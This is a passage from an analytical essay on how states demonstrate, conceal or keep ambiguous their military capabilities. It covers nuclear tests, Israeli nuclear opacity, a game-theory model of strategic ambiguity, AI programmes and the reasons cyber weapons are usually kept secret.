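Brodie counts Hiroshima and Nagasaki as demonstrations too, because the United States used the bombs mainly to impress Japan's leaders. Japan surrendered within days, but the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, and historians still disagree about which event mattered more. The Soviets had already learned of the bomb from their own sources and from the Americans at the Potsdam conference, but Brodie thinks its use must have impressed them. From then on, American secrecy could do little except delay the first Soviet bomb and make it less efficient. Brodie considers even a short delay politically valuable.

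The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and did not announce it. Five days later, an American aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive debris, and on September 23 President Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. The Soviet news agency TASS replied that foreigners might have noticed large construction blasts and that the country had possessed the bomb since 1947.

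Brodie had little doubt that Moscow wanted other countries to detect the explosion. The TASS statement makes this questionable, and a country with one tested device had good reason to fear an attack before it could build more. But Brodie was right that Truman's announcement did not reduce the test's impact. Truman may even have been more convincing than Moscow would have been, since an American president had no obvious reason to invent a Soviet bomb.

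The first Soviet nuclear test greatly changed American estimates. CIA analysts had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work to proceed on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, to try to stay ahead of the Soviets.

### What later tests proved

On October 30, 1961, the Soviet Union set off the largest human-made explosion in history, a bomb of about 50 megatons later nicknamed the Tsar Bomba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had announced the test in advance. The designers had planned for 100 megatons but halved the yield, partly to reduce radioactive fallout. The bomb weighed about 27 tons, and only a specially modified bomber could carry it.

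The explosion proved that Soviet scientists could build enormous hydrogen bombs, which American scientists hardly doubted, but it didn't show how many bombers or missiles could reach the United States. It also alarmed other countries. The UN General Assembly had appealed to Moscow not to carry it out. The Soviets had ended a three-year pause in testing that September, and the United States resumed tests underground within weeks and in the atmosphere the following April. Public fear of fallout later helped produce the 1963 treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

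India and Pakistan used tests to declare themselves nuclear powers, which Israel has never done. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but called the explosion peaceful. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for another test, and Washington persuaded India to stop. To carry out its tests in 1998, India had to hide the preparations more carefully. It then publicly announced three explosions on May 11 and two more on May 13. Pakistan announced five on May 28 and a sixth on May 30.

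After the tests, nobody could seriously doubt that both countries could make nuclear weapons, but their more specific claims were less convincing. Indian officials said one of the first three explosions was a hydrogen bomb of about 45 kilotons and the three together yielded 55 to 60 kilotons. Foreign seismologists estimated the total at roughly 10 to 15 kilotons and found no clear signal from the explosions of May 13. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had helped direct the Indian tests, said the hydrogen bomb had fallen short of its intended yield, but other Indian officials denied it.

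The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan, and the UN Security Council condemned their tests. The tests did not prevent the two countries from fighting a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. Some scholars think nuclear weapons kept that war from spreading, while others think they encouraged Pakistan to take the risk.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, shows that a demonstration can also reveal weakness. The government told China to expect a yield of about 4 kilotons, but American intelligence estimated less than 1. A country could imitate an explosion that small with conventional explosives, so seismic data alone could not confirm that the test was nuclear, but radioactive debris in air samples did. After a larger test in 2009, international monitors found no radioactive gases and had to rely mainly on seismic evidence.

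In January 2016 North Korea claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb. Most foreign experts were skeptical, because the seismic signal was close to that of the country's 2013 test. On September 3, 2017, North Korea repeated the claim after a much larger explosion. The international monitoring network measured a magnitude of 6.1 and the US Geological Survey 6.3. Even the lower figure implied a yield many times that of any earlier North Korean test, which made the claim much harder to dismiss.

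North Korea also launched three intercontinental missiles that year on very steep paths. Other governments could estimate the missiles' range from these flights, but could not tell whether a warhead would survive a normal flight to the United States. The Security Council tightened sanctions, President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and in June 2018 he met its leader, Kim Jong Un. The tests probably made the United States more cautious about attacking, but it had other reasons for caution, including North Korean artillery within range of Seoul.

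### The bomber gap, the missile gap and the Gilpatric speech

The Soviet Union twice persuaded Americans that it had many more weapons than it did. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 new Bison long-range bombers. According to the usual account, ten of them flew past the crowd, circled back out of sight and returned with eight more. American intelligence projected that the Soviets might have as many as 800 long-range bombers by about 1960, but they had fewer than 200. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force over $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

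An analyst who correctly counts the aircraft in such a display can still go badly wrong by underestimating how easy the show is to stage. To apply the probability formula with invented numbers, suppose the analyst thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the Soviets have a large bomber program, and that a large program would stage an impressive flyover 90 percent of the time. If the analyst believes that a small program could manage the same show only 5 percent of the time, the flyover should raise the estimate from 25 to 86 percent. If a small program could manage it 45 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 40 percent.

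The second case, the "missile gap", began with real achievements. In August 1957 the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile, and in October they used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev then exaggerated how many missiles he had. In 1959 he said a single factory had produced 250 in a year. Some American analysts predicted that the Soviets would have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

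American satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 intelligence analysts had reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and even that was probably too high. On October 21 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, exposed the Soviet bluff in a speech to business leaders in Virginia. He said that the United States would have at least as large a force left after a surprise attack as the Soviets could use in striking first. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

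Gilpatric revealed what American intelligence had concluded but did not mention the satellites. Khrushchev could still check the central claim against his own count of Soviet missiles. Words alone are usually a weak signal, but a state can prove that it knows a rival's secret by telling the rival what the secret is, without showing its evidence.

Khrushchev's bluff backfired by contributing to an American buildup that reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles in submarines. It was not the only cause, since Kennedy kept building even after he knew that the gap favored the United States, and the armed services and Congress had their own reasons to want more missiles. Exposing the bluff also carried risks. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and historians say his motives included protecting Cuba and making up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles.

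### When a display changes a rival's estimate

Nuclear explosions impress almost everyone, but most new weapons are less dramatic. In *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Lewis (1989) asks when revealing true information about a hidden capability would make the Soviets more cautious. Lewis worried that the better the United States hid its strength, the more the Soviets would overestimate their own chances in a war.

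He argues that to stop a crisis, a revealed capability should be shocking and credible, and the rival's top political leaders must be able to understand it. It must also appear decisive in the war they are considering. Few capabilities meet this standard. Technical disclosures usually impress specialists on intelligence and operational staffs, and the message may weaken or become distorted on its way to the leaders. Even leaders who understand it may go ahead for political reasons.

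Brodie also thought that a weapon's place in the wider military competition mattered more than its technical quality. He argued that a fast American bomber able to carry atomic bombs deep into the Soviet Union would make a greater impression than even a revolutionary American submarine. The Soviets could hope to copy the submarine, and submarines were more useful to them than to the United States.

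The number of weapons also matters. Brodie expected disclosure to have more effect and fewer drawbacks as a weapon moved from prototype to large-scale production. Because numbers matter, a state may want to hide how many weapons it has even when their design is public. Brodie disputes the common account of the mitrailleuse, the French machine gun that Mahnken uses as an example of excessive secrecy. Officers from several armies, including Prussia's, had inspected the gun in Brussels. In Brodie's view, France tried to hide that it was building the gun in large numbers and planned to rely on it in battle.

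A state also has to choose how to disclose a capability. Mahnken lists speeches, parades, flyovers, arms shows, leaks to the press and displays left in view of satellites. He reports that China long concealed new weapons to avoid provoking a concerted response, but has more recently chosen to display them, as in 2015. A parade can show that a missile exists and roughly how large it is, but not whether it can hit a target.

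Lewis is more hopeful about occasional disclosures in peacetime. An enemy whose planners have been surprised a few times may worry about what else they have missed, and its leaders may trust their staffs' forecasts less. But the state would need to know how the enemy assesses its forces, what the enemy already knows and which channels it believes. If it revealed secrets too regularly, it could become predictable, give away too much or gain a reputation for scheming. Lewis offers these as propositions to study and does not measure how often such disclosures have worked.

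### The American space weapons announcement of 2026

On September 14, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told a conference near Washington that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" capable of defending its forces, but he gave almost no other details. Smith (2026) reports in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* that when an interviewer on stage asked for more, Meink replied that he had thought carefully about the phrase and would simply repeat it. The United States, Russia and China had all tested anti-satellite weapons before, but no Pentagon official had spoken so directly about American weapons already in space.

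Meink did not say what kind of weapons they were, how many there were or when the United States had launched them, and he declined to explain the timing of the announcement. He called the disclosure necessary for deterrence but said that details would defeat its purpose (Stassis, *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, 2026). A Space Force spokesperson told ABC News that commanders could use the weapons for offense as well as defense, and that open communication strengthens deterrence and prevents adversaries from miscalculating (*Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space*, 2026).

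The announcement was part of what *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) describes as a concerted push to speak more openly about threats in orbit and American responses to them. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suggested on X that Meink might mean jammers, which interfere with satellites' signals and create no debris. She told Smith that Russia and China have them and that she assumed the United States did too. She thought the aim of the announcement might be to deter attacks on satellites, to present the Space Force as a fighting service in its own right, or both.

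*US military has 'on-orbit' space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals* (Novelly, 2026) reports that some experts thought the statement might lead Russia and China to act more openly themselves. Samson predicted that the two countries would either cite it as proof of American misconduct or use it to justify their own offensive programs. She thought both outcomes would be bad for the United States, which depends on space more than any other country. In *The space war conversation has dramatically changed* (Demarest, 2026), Thomas González Roberts of Georgia Tech said the statement gave rivals evidence for their claim that an arms race in space had already begun. But he thought greater candor could also help negotiations if it led to clearer doctrine and more openness from other countries.

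The first official reactions largely matched these predictions. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space, and a Chinese military analyst said that other countries might be forced to respond (The Straits Times, *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race*, 2026). Russia's foreign ministry accused Washington of ignoring the catastrophic consequences of war in orbit, and said that resolutions Russia had co-written against space weapons would go before the UN General Assembly the next month (The Straits Times, *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences*, 2026).

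Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the news did not surprise Moscow, according to the Russian newspaper report *Рябков* (AiF, 2026). He might have said so even if it had. But if Russia and China were already almost certain that the weapons existed, Meink's statement could not have changed their estimates much, and it gave them nothing to measure. They did learn that Washington was now willing to admit having such weapons, which may matter in diplomacy, but a military planner could learn little from it about how a war in space would go.

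### What makes a demonstration informative

The same tests apply to a bomb, a satellite or a piece of software. A demonstration tells a rival more if:

- a state without the capability could not produce the same result, or could do so only at great expense
- the rival can observe and measure the result itself, or learn of it from someone it trusts
- the conditions are close to those of a real conflict, including the defenses the weapon would face and the means of delivering it
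- the state can repeat the result, and the rival can judge how many such weapons it has
- the rival's leaders can understand the result and see how it affects their plans

A state also wants the demonstration to give little help to anyone trying to counter or copy the capability. Nuclear tests do this unusually well, because other countries can detect the explosion from thousands of miles away, while the explosion destroys the mechanism. Deciding whether to demonstrate a clandestine capability is much harder, because a rival may believe in it only after examining how it works or seeing it defeat the rival's own defenses.

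## Israel's nuclear opacity as a middle course

Israel has never announced that it has nuclear weapons, but almost every government believes that it does. *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026) gives the usual public estimate of about 90 warheads. Israel's policy is the best-known example of opacity, which means letting others believe in a capability while never officially confirming it. Opacity is a middle course between declaring a capability, as India and Pakistan did by testing nuclear weapons, and saying nothing about it, as the United States did in the 1960s with its tracking of Soviet submarines.

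### How the policy arose

Israel began building a reactor near the desert town of Dimona in the late 1950s, with French help. In early 1960 some American diplomats noticed the construction site from an Israeli helicopter, and their escort told them it was a textile factory. Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) reports that Israeli officials still joke about the "textile factory", as Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu did in a July 2026 speech. American teams visited Dimona during the 1960s but never found the underground plant that produced plutonium for bombs. According to an Israeli television documentary, officials walled off the elevator to it before the visitors arrived.

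Some Americans were suspicious anyway. *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (Avner Cohen, 2020) describes a newly declassified record from January 1965 in which Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats he was nearly certain that Israel had started a weapons project.

Israel's official position was that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Shimon Peres, then a senior defense official, gave President Kennedy a version of this promise in 1963. In November 1968 the Pentagon official Paul Warnke asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, to define "introduce". Rabin answered that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested nor advertised it, a definition that allowed Israel to build bombs without breaking its promise.

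The Nixon administration had to decide whether to accept Israel's undeclared nuclear program. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) presents declassified documents from the debate. Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, but American officials did not conclude until 1968 or 1969 that a bomb was close. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and others wanted to restrain the program. The obvious way to apply pressure was to delay the F-4 Phantom jets that Israel had ordered, but Nixon refused. Burr and Cohen (2014) find that he overrode a near consensus among his senior officials.

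Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir on September 26, 1969. No written record of their conversation is available, but later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test, declare or otherwise reveal a nuclear weapon. The White House then stopped pressing Israel and ended the visits to Dimona. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, that Israel did not intend to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Israel's nuclear secrets that Peres shared with Kissinger in 1965* (Cohen, 2020) calls the result a "binational policy" because it needed both countries to stay silent.

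The most important leak came in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the Sunday Times of London photographs and a detailed technical account of the plant. Experts who studied his evidence thought Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most people had assumed. Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome, abducted him and took him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The government did not confirm his account, but its treatment of him made it more believable.

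### What opacity depends on

Opacity works because a weapon can deter as long as rivals believe it exists, while many of the political problems it creates arise only when someone confirms it. Acknowledgment could trigger American sanctions or arms embargoes. It would also embarrass American officials when they tell other countries not to build bombs. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told the reporters that an Israeli announcement might increase pressure on other countries in the region to follow.

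American officials took this difference seriously. In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israel's program. American intelligence was already convinced that Israel had the bomb, but the department wanted to give a vaguer answer. Its officials feared that a clear statement, if leaked, "would have the effect of fact" and cause trouble in the Middle East and among allies.

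For opacity to continue, rivals need convincing evidence from sources other than the Israeli government. Vanunu provided it, and had no obvious reason to make Israel look strong. Satellite photographs also help. In November 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* covered American researchers' latest assessment of the arsenal and of new building work at Dimona. Israeli officials also have to stay silent, although the policy can survive a slip. In 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert seemed to include Israel in a list of nuclear powers, and his office denied that he had meant it.

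The policy also depends on the United States being willing not to press Israel about its arsenal, and that willingness is under strain. In May 2026, thirty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the State Department for information about the arsenal. They argued that the United States was fighting Iran alongside a country whose possible nuclear weapons Washington would not acknowledge. Joaquin Castro, who led the group, thinks it is dangerous not to know what would lead Israel to use them. When Castro questioned Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June, Rubio said that "most of the world assesses that they do" have a nuclear weapons program. According to Jewish Insider's *Rubio defends Israeli operations in Lebanon, despite Trump-Netanyahu spat* (2026), he also stressed that Israel has never acknowledged having one.

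It is less clear that silence persuaded Israel's rivals not to build their own bombs. The best evidence that it did is Egypt, which ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 although its leaders had long suspected that Israel had the bomb. Iraq is evidence that it did not. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of Iraq's dealings with the countries trying to disarm it, describes a 1978 meeting in which Saddam Hussein complained that Israel's nuclear monopoly let it dictate "red lines" to Arab states. After taking power the next year, he ordered work on a weapons option. Israel also protected its monopoly by force, bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

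### Whether opacity deterred attacks

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, when both had reason to think it had nuclear weapons or could soon assemble them. Opacity did not prevent the war, but its defenders point out that the two armies fought for land Israel had occupied in 1967 and did not try to conquer Israel itself. Fear of a nuclear response could explain this restraint, but so could Egypt's dependence on air defense missiles that covered only a strip near the Suez Canal, and President Anwar Sadat's wish to use a limited success to restart negotiations.

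Israeli leaders may have considered abandoning opacity during the fighting. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of Meir's ministers, told Avner Cohen many years later that Defense Minister Moshe Dayan had proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and that Meir had rejected it. If Azaryahu remembered correctly, Dayan doubted that the unspoken threat was enough.

In 1991 Iraq fired about 40 Scud missiles at Israeli territory during the Gulf War. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle 2009) reports that Saddam said he ordered the attacks himself. He almost certainly believed Israel had nuclear weapons, because Iraq had prepared for possible Israeli nuclear strikes a decade earlier. He had chemical weapons but did not put chemical warheads on the missiles, and Israel's nuclear weapons may have been one reason. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary, said publicly during the war that Israel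 might answer a chemical attack with unconventional weapons, a threat Israel would not make itself. But the United States had also threatened Iraq with devastating retaliation, and Iraq's chemical warheads might not have worked well.

The recent fighting with Iran offers less support for the claim that Israel's nuclear opacity deters attacks. Asadian's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* describes Iran's first direct attack on Israel from its own territory, in April 2024, with more than 200 missiles and drones, and a second missile attack that October. The two countries fought again in June 2025. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States launched a joint attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

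The following month Iranian missiles struck Dimona and Arad. NDTV's *Iran's Missile Strike On Dimona Stress-Tests Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* reports nearly 200 injuries and describes the attack as retaliation for strikes on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. At least one missile landed near the nuclear research center, according to *Strikes Near Israel’s Nuclear Research Center Mark New Phase of War* (2026), but international inspectors reported no damage to the center. Iran may have avoided hitting the reactor because it feared a nuclear response, aimed at the reactor and missed, or wanted only to send a warning.

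None of these attacks threatened to destroy Israel, so they reveal little about whether its weapons would deter one that did. They are also a poor test of opacity, because Iraq and Iran both believed Israel had nuclear weapons and would probably have learned little from an official announcement. Pakistan and India fought in Kargil a year after openly testing their weapons. JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) argues that nuclear weapons could help Israel deter non-nuclear enemies, but the record suggests that they do little to deter limited attacks, whether or not they are declared.

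### A model of strategic ambiguity

Israel's rivals are nearly certain that it has the bomb, but a state can also benefit when its rivals don't know whether it is armed. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses game theory to study this kind of ambiguity. Its model has a big power, A, that everyone knows is armed, and a small power, B, that starts without advanced weapons. B can pay to develop them, but the project may fail. A cannot see whether B has tried or succeeded. B can prove whether it has the weapons by admitting inspectors, who never make mistakes. A then decides whether to attack.

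Each side also has a secret about its own preferences. Only A knows how much it would gain from attacking, and only B knows whether it is "normal" or "crazy". In the model, a crazy B's weapons would be much more dangerous to A, perhaps because B might share them with terrorists. Inspectors who count B's weapons still cannot tell which type B is.

A's payoffs are:

| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
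| **A attacks** | *a* − *c* | *a* |
| **A does not attack** | −*d* | 0 |

Here *a* is A's gain from attacking an unarmed B, *c* is the harm that B's weapons would do to A in a war, and *d* is the cost to A of leaving an armed B alone. If A thinks B is armed with probability *q*, it gains by attacking when

*a* > *q*(*c* − *d*),

where *d* is an average over the kinds of B that might be armed.

Suppose *c* is 10 and *d* is 1. If A would gain 3 from attacking, it will attack B if it knows B is unarmed, but not if it thinks the probability that B is armed is above one-third. If A would gain only 0.9, a probability just above 10 percent is enough to deter it. Silence can therefore protect an unarmed state, an effect known as "deterrence by doubt".

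An armed B may also prefer silence. A crazy B values its weapons more, so A may take a sudden announcement as a sign that B is crazy. If *d* then rises to 20, the right side of the formula becomes negative, and A may attack even if attacking an unarmed B would have left A worse off.

Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on cases where B would certainly try to arm if it could not hide the result, since an unarmed B would be an easy target. Ambiguity gives an ordinary B some protection without weapons, so it may arm only some of the time. It can't refrain altogether, because A would then stop worrying about it. Ambiguity can therefore benefit the big power too, because it may face fewer armed rivals.

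Ambiguity does not necessarily reduce the number of attacks. In an invented example that fits the model, weapons projects succeed 80 percent of the time, and one B in ten is crazy and has a *d* of 20 instead of 1. A's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and *c* is again 10. Suppose B's costs lead a normal B to try to arm half the time under ambiguity. B then ends up armed 44 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent under full disclosure, but the chance of an attack rises from about 22 to 38 percent. Some of the additional attacks are mistakes, because A would have left B alone had it known B was armed.

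The model also shows when ambiguity stops being useful. If even a crazy B's weapons would not worry A very much, an armed B has no reason to hide them, and A will take silence as proof of weakness. If weapons are very expensive, B won't build them anyway, so A loses nothing by demanding openness. If they are very cheap, B will probably build them whether or not it can hide them, and at least some leaders of A would do better with inspections. In one equilibrium, A can discourage B from arming by sending a friendly message, but B will not trust the message if A is too likely to be a hawk that intends to attack in any case.

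Israel does not fit the model neatly. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a blog post on a seminar about the paper, calls Israel the most puzzling of the usual examples, because people generally believe it has the weapons. With *q* close to 1, doubt contributes little to deterrence. Israel's silence mainly helps it in its relations with its patron, which the model does not include.

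### Saddam Hussein's ambiguity

Iraq is closer to the model, and its ambiguity ended in disaster. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Saddam ordered his chemical and biological weapons destroyed, but did much of it secretly, without UN inspectors to verify it. Iraq then spent years obstructing inspections and giving incomplete answers. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely on the claim that Saddam still had such weapons, and found no active program.

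The best-known explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to stay afraid. According to a study of Iraqi records and interviews cited by Baliga and Sjöström, he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. He told the FBI in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American reaction to his refusal of inspectors, according to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this kind of problem. One adversary is tempted to attack a state if it is weak and another if it is becoming strong, so ambiguity can be a reasonable choice for a state that faces both.

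*Sanctions with Inspectors* disputes this account of Saddam's motives. It draws on captured Iraqi records and finds no new evidence that he was bluffing to deter Iran, Israel or his own people. Instead, Iraqi officials feared that each confession about past programs would bring more punishment, so they tried to admit only what their opponents already knew. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes how both new admissions and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Saddam may also have wanted to keep inspectors away from the security services that protected him. He could have had all of these motives at once, and he was a prisoner explaining a catastrophic decision when he spoke to the FBI.

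Whatever Saddam intended, he lacked the conditions that helped Israel. The UN had made sanctions relief depend on proof of disarmament, so silence itself counted as a violation. He had no powerful patron to protect him from an American attack. After September 11, 2001, American leaders also said they feared he would give weapons to terrorists. In the model, this makes *d* larger than *c*, so a higher probability that Iraq is armed becomes a reason to attack.

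### Whether an AI program could use opacity

A state AI program can easily meet the first of Israel's conditions, because rivals get a lot of evidence without any government's approval. Companies sell their models to the public, and their employees publish research, change jobs and talk to reporters. Official silence is much harder to maintain. Israel had to guard one main site and could imprison a technician who talked, but a government that relies on private companies cannot keep them quiet in the same way, since they need to advertise their models to sell them. A cautious public release can also mislead rivals by making a country's best systems look weaker than they are.

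Opacity also suits nuclear weapons because a country either has them or does not. The evidence Vanunu leaked forty years ago is still a reason to believe that Israel has an arsenal. AI capability comes in degrees and changes from month to month, so a leak about one model may mean little once a rival has released a better one. To keep others believing in its lead, a state would need regular new leaks, and each would make it harder to stay silent.

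The closest nuclear comparison is a country that could build a bomb but has not. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) treats this ability as a spectrum of technologies and skills. By October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks, and during the conflict that followed its officials threatened for the first time to build one. The article tests the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's theory that such a capability can deter if the country can make bomb fuel, has a lot at stake and keeps its intentions unclear. Iran arguably met all three conditions, but Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a state may be most vulnerable when it has completed some but not all of the steps toward a weapon. An AI program may never reach a final step that rivals would recognize.

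States would also gain less by keeping quiet about AI. Israel's silence spared the United States from applying its own nonproliferation policy, but no treaty sets a similar limit on AI that governments could agree to overlook. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, have no patron whose pressure they need to avoid. A smaller state that depends on American chips or models might have one, and could then have a reason to copy Israel.

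Opacity about how a government uses AI may work better than opacity about how good its models are. Rivals may know that a company has built a powerful model but not whether the armed forces have connected it to their missile defenses. That question has a yes-or-no answer that fewer people know, and a government can refuse to discuss it while rivals plan for the possibility. But Iraq's experience is a warning here too. If a rival thinks such a system could start a war by accident, it may see leaving the system alone as more dangerous than attacking it, in which case doubt would make an attack more likely.

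## Why cyber capabilities are usually kept hidden

A state that reveals how it breaks into a network usually helps the target keep it out, so it can rarely demonstrate a cyber weapon as safely as it can test a nuclear bomb. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, describe nuclear weapons and offensive cyber operations as nearly complete opposites in this respect. Nuclear powers can display their arsenals because their rivals have no good defense against them.

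### How a cyber weapon expires

Suppose a government wants to be able to switch off a rival's power station during a crisis. Its hackers first need a way into the station's network. They might steal an engineer's password or use a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Code that takes advantage of a flaw is called an exploit. Once inside, the hackers install hidden software so they can return, and study the network to learn which machines control the turbines. Then they write code to disrupt those machines and test it on similar equipment. The work can take years, and the finished code may be useless against any other station.

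The weapon can fail if any part of this chain breaks. The software's maker may fix the flaw with an update, known as a patch, or the station may replace its computers for unrelated reasons. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Pentagon advisory board that compared cyber weapons with guided bombs and concluded that a military cannot store a cyber weapon and be confident that it will work when needed.

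A specific threat makes a cyberattack much more likely to fail. If a government announces that it can switch off a particular power station, its rival's engineers know which network to search. They can reinstall the station's software, change the passwords or disconnect the controls from outside networks. If they find the flaw and report it, the maker's patch will protect every other customer too, and the attacker could lose access to many other targets.

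The value of keeping a flaw secret depends on how long it would otherwise remain usable. In 2017 the RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied about 200 zero-day exploits and found that they lasted almost seven years on average. They estimated that outsiders would discover only about 6 percent of such a collection in a year. The exploits came from a single source and may not be typical, but the figures suggest that a state can give up years of use by revealing one.

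### What happened to known and suspected tools

Stuxnet, the best-known cyber weapon, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speeds while operators saw normal readings. It used four zero-days in Microsoft Windows. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010, and Microsoft had patched all four flaws by the end of the year. Journalists later traced it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it.

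The attackers behind Stuxnet wanted to slow Iran's nuclear program, and they did not need Iran to know who was responsible. They also had time because, as Bahrami and colleagues point out, Stuxnet did not have to destroy particular centrifuges on a particular day. A weapon meant for war usually has to work on schedule, alongside aircraft and troops.

The New York Times reported in 2016 that the United States had prepared a cyberattack plan, called Nitro Zeus, to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and parts of its power grid if diplomacy over its nuclear program failed and war followed. The plan reportedly involved thousands of people and required placing hidden software in Iranian networks in advance. The United States shelved it after the 2015 nuclear agreement. If Iran's leaders had known about the plan, they might have bargained differently, but they might also have searched their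 networks and removed the software.

It is harder to tell whether American interference caused North Korean missile tests to fail. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missile program in 2014. Most of North Korea's tests of its Musudan missile in 2016 failed, but new missiles often fail, and some outside experts blamed ordinary engineering problems. This uncertainty would protect a real sabotage program, because North Korean engineers could not be sure what to fix. It would also weaken deterrence, because North Korea's leaders could blame the failures on their own engineers. The country's successful long-range tests in 2017 did not settle the question, because they used different missiles.

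A state can also lose its tools without choosing to reveal them. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. The following April it released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organizations had not installed it.

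In May 2017, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion.

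Using a cyber weapon can also reveal it to the target, who can sometimes recover it intact and use it against someone else. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of NSA tools in 2016, before the Shadow Brokers released them. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt the tools after observing an American attack.

### Why specific cyber threats rarely work

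Gartzke and Lindsay argue that the need for secrecy creates a commitment problem, which makes cyber operations better for winning a conflict than for warning an opponent. A threat can force a concession only if it still holds while the target decides, but a state that proves it can carry out a cyberattack cannot guarantee that it will still be able to a week later.

Suppose a target would lose 20 units from a cyberattack and 5 from giving in to the attacker's demand. If the attack were certain to work, the target should give in. But if the attacker, to prove its threat, has to reveal so much that the target has an 80 percent chance of blocking the attack in time, the expected loss from refusing is 0.20 × 20 = 4. That is less than 5, so the target should refuse.

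The attacker could keep the details to itself, but the target would then have little reason to believe its claim. It could also attack first and threaten to do so again, but the target would learn from the first attack and might block the second. These problems are smaller when the target cannot respond quickly, perhaps because it relies on old equipment that nobody can update without shutting down a factory.

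In 2016 an official at Cyber Command, which conducts cyber operations for the American military, described an interest in "loud" tools that a target could trace to the United States. Spies want to avoid detection, but a military force may want its opponent to know who is responsible and why. One way to make a tool loud would be to include a coded signature that only its owner could have produced. The signature would make an attack easier to interpret as a warning, but the target could still patch the flaw that the tool exploited.

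### Hidden attacks on nuclear command

Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about combining cyber secrecy with nuclear deterrence. Lindsay (2019) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that a nuclear threat depends on the network connecting warheads, missiles and warning satellites with political leaders. A rival that secretly broke into this network might be able to block a launch order or feed false information to commanders, but announcing the break-in would help the other side repair the damage. The owner of the weapons would therefore keep making threats it might no longer be able to carry out.

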